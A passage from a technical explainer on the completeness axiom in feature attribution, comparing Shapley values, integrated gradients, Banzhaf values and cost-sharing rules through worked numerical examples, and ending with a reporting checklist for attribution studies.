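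In the product example from the section on Shapley values, x1·x2 + 1 at (2, 3) with a baseline of (1, 1), the coalitions {x1}, {x2} and {x1, x2} are worth 1, 2 and 5 after subtracting the base value 2. The game is therefore a sum of simple games with weights 1 for x1, 2 for x2 and 2 for the pair. Splitting the pair's 2 equally gives 1 + 1 = 2 for x1 and 2 + 1 = 3 for x2.

Shapley's theorem takes the game, or value function, as given. It therefore doesn't determine what replaces an absent feature or which background data to use, although both choices can change every share. Lundberg and Lee's version also assumes a fixed value function, but it replaces some of Shapley's axioms with a consistency condition: if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first model.

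The corresponding results for integrated gradients concern path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. All path methods are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman (2004) from cost-sharing theory, according to which only path methods satisfy all four of completeness, linearity, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance means that any two networks that compute the same function get the same contributions.

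That summary needs qualifying. The theorem has to include averages over paths, because single-reference Shapley values are such averages and satisfy all four axioms. It must also require a further condition, because the method that gave 10.5 and −9.5 satisfies the four axioms too. In that example, no path on which both inputs only rise could give x2 a negative contribution, since x1·x2 never falls as x2 rises. A natural condition in cost sharing is that nobody pays a negative share if the cost never falls as demand rises.

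Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. This doesn't settle the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values, as their own example shows. The function min(x1, x2) outputs 1 at (1, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x1 is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients attributes the full output to x1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither can raise the output while the other is at 0. Symmetry doesn't require equal attributions here, since the inputs have different values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

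Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) found three further sets of axioms that lead to integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that each result also restricts the kind of method in advance. None of the results determines the baseline.

### Dividing a fixed cost

Economists encountered the problem of the leftover constant before machine-learning researchers did. Aumann–Shapley prices divide the joint cost of several products among them. Each product's price is its marginal cost, averaged as all quantities rise in proportion from zero to their actual levels. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives the integrated gradients of the cost function C with a baseline of zero. At quantities x, the total revenue is C(x) − C(0), so these prices recover the whole cost only if C(0), the cost of producing nothing, is zero.

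Suppose the function from the opening section's linear example, 2·x1 + x2 + 3, is a factory's cost, where 3 is the rent. At quantities (1, 2), unit prices of 2 and 1 bring in 4, but the factory costs 7 to run. In 1983, the economists Mirman, Samet and Tauman proposed covering a fixed cost by raising all prices in the same proportion. The last row of the linear example used the same rule, so each product brings in 3.5.

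This repair violates linearity. Suppose one workshop costs x1 + 3 and another costs x2, and each makes one unit of its own product. With separate accounts, the products are charged 4 and 1. If the workshops merge their accounts, the total cost is x1 + x2 + 3 and each product is charged 2.5.

A factory has to recover its rent, but an analyst doesn't have to divide a network's constant among its inputs. Proportional division also works better for costs, because the variable part of a cost is normally positive, while a network's contributions can nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −0.9 and the output at the baseline is 5, so the output is 5.1. Proportional division multiplies both contributions by 51 to make them sum to the output, which gives 51 and −45.9. If the contributions cancelled exactly, no factor could make them sum to the output, which would be 5.

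### Methods that give up completeness

The Banzhaf value is a player's average effect over all coalitions of the other players, with equal weight for each coalition. Shapley values instead give equal weight to each order of arrival. With two players the results are the same, but with three they can differ:

| A coalition is worth 1 if it contains | Shapley value of each player | Banzhaf value of each player | Banzhaf total |
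|---|---|---|---|
| all three players | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| at least two players | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The full coalition is worth 1 in both games, so the Banzhaf total can be too small or too large. Each value still has a clear meaning as the player's expected effect if every other player has an independent 50% chance of being present. An analyst who wants that number has no reason to require the values to add up to a particular total.

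Path-weighted integrated gradients follows the usual straight line but multiplies the gradient at each point by a weight g(α). The contributions then miss F(x) − F(x′) by

∫ (1 − g(α)) · F′(α) dα

where F′(α) is the rate at which the output changes along the line. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, state that this error vanishes only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. That is too strict, since for a linear function any weights that average 1 also work.

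Their own method draws baselines at random from the line between x′ and x and averages the resulting attributions. They prove that this is the same as using weights that rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The contributions sum exactly to F(x) minus the average output at the sampled baselines, so the method is complete for that difference rather than for F(x) − F(x′). For F = x² + 3 at x = 1, with uniform sampling from a baseline of 0, the contribution is 0.67 and the average output is 3.33, which add up to the output of 4.

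Kamalov and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce noise. When they added random noise to the gradients of three small functions, the variance of the contributions was about a third of its value under integrated gradients. For the linear function, it was 0.0033 instead of 0.0099. But the method also halves the contributions for a linear function, and doubling them to restore the original total would raise the variance to 0.0133, which is higher than under integrated gradients. The method should do better when most of the change in output happens close to the input, where the weights are near 1.

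*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) adapts integrated gradients to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. A graph has no straight line between two nodes, so the method follows all the shortest paths along the graph's links and adds their results. According to the proof, the total equals the change in output between the two nodes times the number of paths. But the definition also divides each path's result by the path's length, and the proof omits this factor. With two shortest paths of three links each and a change in output of 0.6, the proof implies a total of 1.2 and the definition gives 0.4, before any error from moving in large steps. Averaging over the paths without dividing by their length would give 0.6.

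This mistake in the sum of the scores matters little for finding useful nodes, which is the purpose Simpson and colleagues tested. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, selected the nodes above 0.8, and measured how much the prediction fell when they set those nodes' features to zero. Their method beat the versions of integrated gradients on all four synthetic datasets and on two of the three real ones.

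### What rescaling does

If contributions have the wrong sum, an analyst can multiply them all by the target divided by their current total. This rescaling keeps the ratios between them, and for both games in the table it turns Banzhaf values into Shapley values, but it breaks linearity. For example, we can add to the first game a second one in which a coalition is worth 1 whenever it contains player 1. The Banzhaf values of the combined game are 1.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which become 1.43, 0.29 and 0.29 after rescaling to a total of 2. Rescaling each game separately and adding the results gives 1.33, 0.33 and 0.33.

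Adding an equal amount to every contribution can make Banzhaf values complete. This preserves linearity but violates sensitivity, because even irrelevant components receive something. Shapley's theorem shows that any adjustment that makes Banzhaf values complete either turns them into Shapley values or breaks one of the other axioms.

Rescaling can also make the numbers lose their original meaning. In the two-vector example from the section on the final normalization, the removal effects of 0.6 and −0.4 sum to 0.2, but the logit is 0.6. Multiplying them by 3 gives 1.8 and −1.2, which sum to the logit but no longer equal the effects of removing each vector. Showing the gap as a separate bar keeps the original removal effects.

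### Complete attributions can be uninformative

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that users of any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour near an input. Completeness here means that the contributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over a distribution of baselines.

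A simple case with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 shows how this can happen:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Contribution of x | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each function has only one input, so every complete method gives it a contribution of 1. Raising x slightly would increase the first output, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. The contribution is the same in all three rows, so a rule that uses it alone to predict whether a small increase in x would raise the output must predict a rise with the same probability in each. The rule is therefore as likely to predict a rise wrongly in the second or third row as correctly in the first.

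The argument depends on several conditions:

- The models must be flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input. For a model known to be linear, the contribution divided by x − x′ is the slope.
- Some of the baselines must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Otherwise the contribution depends only on the model's behaviour within that neighbourhood.
- Linearity must ensure that when a function is a sum of one-input functions, each input's contribution depends only on its own part. The ordinary definition is too weak. With two inputs, a method could report the slope with respect to x1 as the first contribution and assign the rest of the change in output to x2. That method is complete and linear in the ordinary sense, yet it reveals the slope exactly.

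The result also describes the worst case. It shows that some possible models have misleading contributions, but not how often training produces such models.

The theorem doesn't imply that disagreement among attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey read it that way. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on all three functions in the table, and neither reveals the slope.

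Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question first and then query the model directly. At x = 2.1, the three functions output 1.05, 1 and 0.9, so one extra run is enough to answer the question about the slope. This is good advice when the question concerns a specific change to the input. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the output came to differ from a reference case, because that difference can't be divided among many inputs with a single run.

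*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own theorem as bleaker than this one. It describes the functions in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof as complex, with many linear pieces, whereas its own result shows that assigning one contribution to each feature fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that assign contributions to groups of features. Groups are a sensible way to handle interactions, since the product x1·x2 can be credited to the pair without an arbitrary split. But they don't solve the problem in the table, where the only input has nothing to be grouped with.

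*Feature Attribution from First Principles* gives up completeness and sensitivity and keeps only linearity. It assigns contributions to simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then builds other functions from these. In one version, an input's contribution is the average output when that input keeps its value and the others vary evenly between 0 and 1. For 2·x1 + x2 + 3 at (1, 1), where the output is 6, x1 gets 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 and x2 gets 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Both are meaningful averages, but each includes the whole constant, so a reader who took them for parts of the output would count the constant twice.

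### The case for and against the axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check on whether a method's accounting is comprehensive. They consider it most useful when the score is used as a number, as with an insurance premium, and not only to choose the top label. If a customer's premium is 120 above the reference and the contributions sum to 80, then 40 of the difference is unexplained.

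Completeness also keeps contributions on the same scale as the output, which helps when an analyst combines them. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains a model that represents each signal with many features. The paper adds the contributions of a signal's features because averaging them would break completeness. For instance, if a heart-rate signal has ten features that contribute 0.05 each, the signal contributes 0.5. Their average, 0.05, would make the signal look less important than the patient's age, if age contributes 0.2.

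Checking the sum can also help find errors. A gap between the sum and the expected total can mean that the software left out a constant or used too few integration steps. The check can't identify a poor baseline, since every baseline has its own correct total. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial when the methods being compared are complete by design.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive. When a single input determines the output, they force its contribution to depend only on the outputs at two points, as in the three-function table. They also make complete methods resemble gradient times input on nearly linear models, so those methods may share its known faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images.

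Whether these objections matter depends on what the attribution is for. Completeness is essential for dividing a total, because otherwise part of the total goes unexplained, but it is only a minimum requirement, since the equal split also meets it. For predicting the effect of a change, completeness is unnecessary and can distort the prediction, as the rescaled removal effects showed.

### Reporting targets and references

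Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. To make the sum of the attributions interpretable, a study should state the exact output it explains (for example a logit, a probability or a loss), the baseline or background data, the rule for absent features, the axioms that the method satisfies, and the number of samples or integration steps. It should also disclose any display changes, such as taking absolute values, because the displayed values can then fail to add up to the required total.

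For the product example with marginal removal, the entries could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and input | x1·x2 + 1 at (2, 3) |
| Reference | background rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally weighted |
| Rule for absent features | marginal |
| Axioms | completeness for f(x) minus the average output, symmetry, sensitivity, linearity |
| Approximation | none, since all four coalitions were computed |

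The checklist includes the reference a study used but not the output at that reference. One line is enough to add it, such as "The base value is 1.5, the contributions are 2.5 and 3, and the total is 7, equal to the output." Without the 1.5, a reader can't check the sum or see that more than a fifth of the output is attributed to neither feature.

Sarpong and Commey largely exclude attributions to a network's internal parts from their survey, so those attributions need further entries. A study using direct logit attribution should state whether the software folded the biases, whether it froze the normalization scale, and how much of the logit comes from constants. If the components are dictionary features, the study should also report the reconstruction error.
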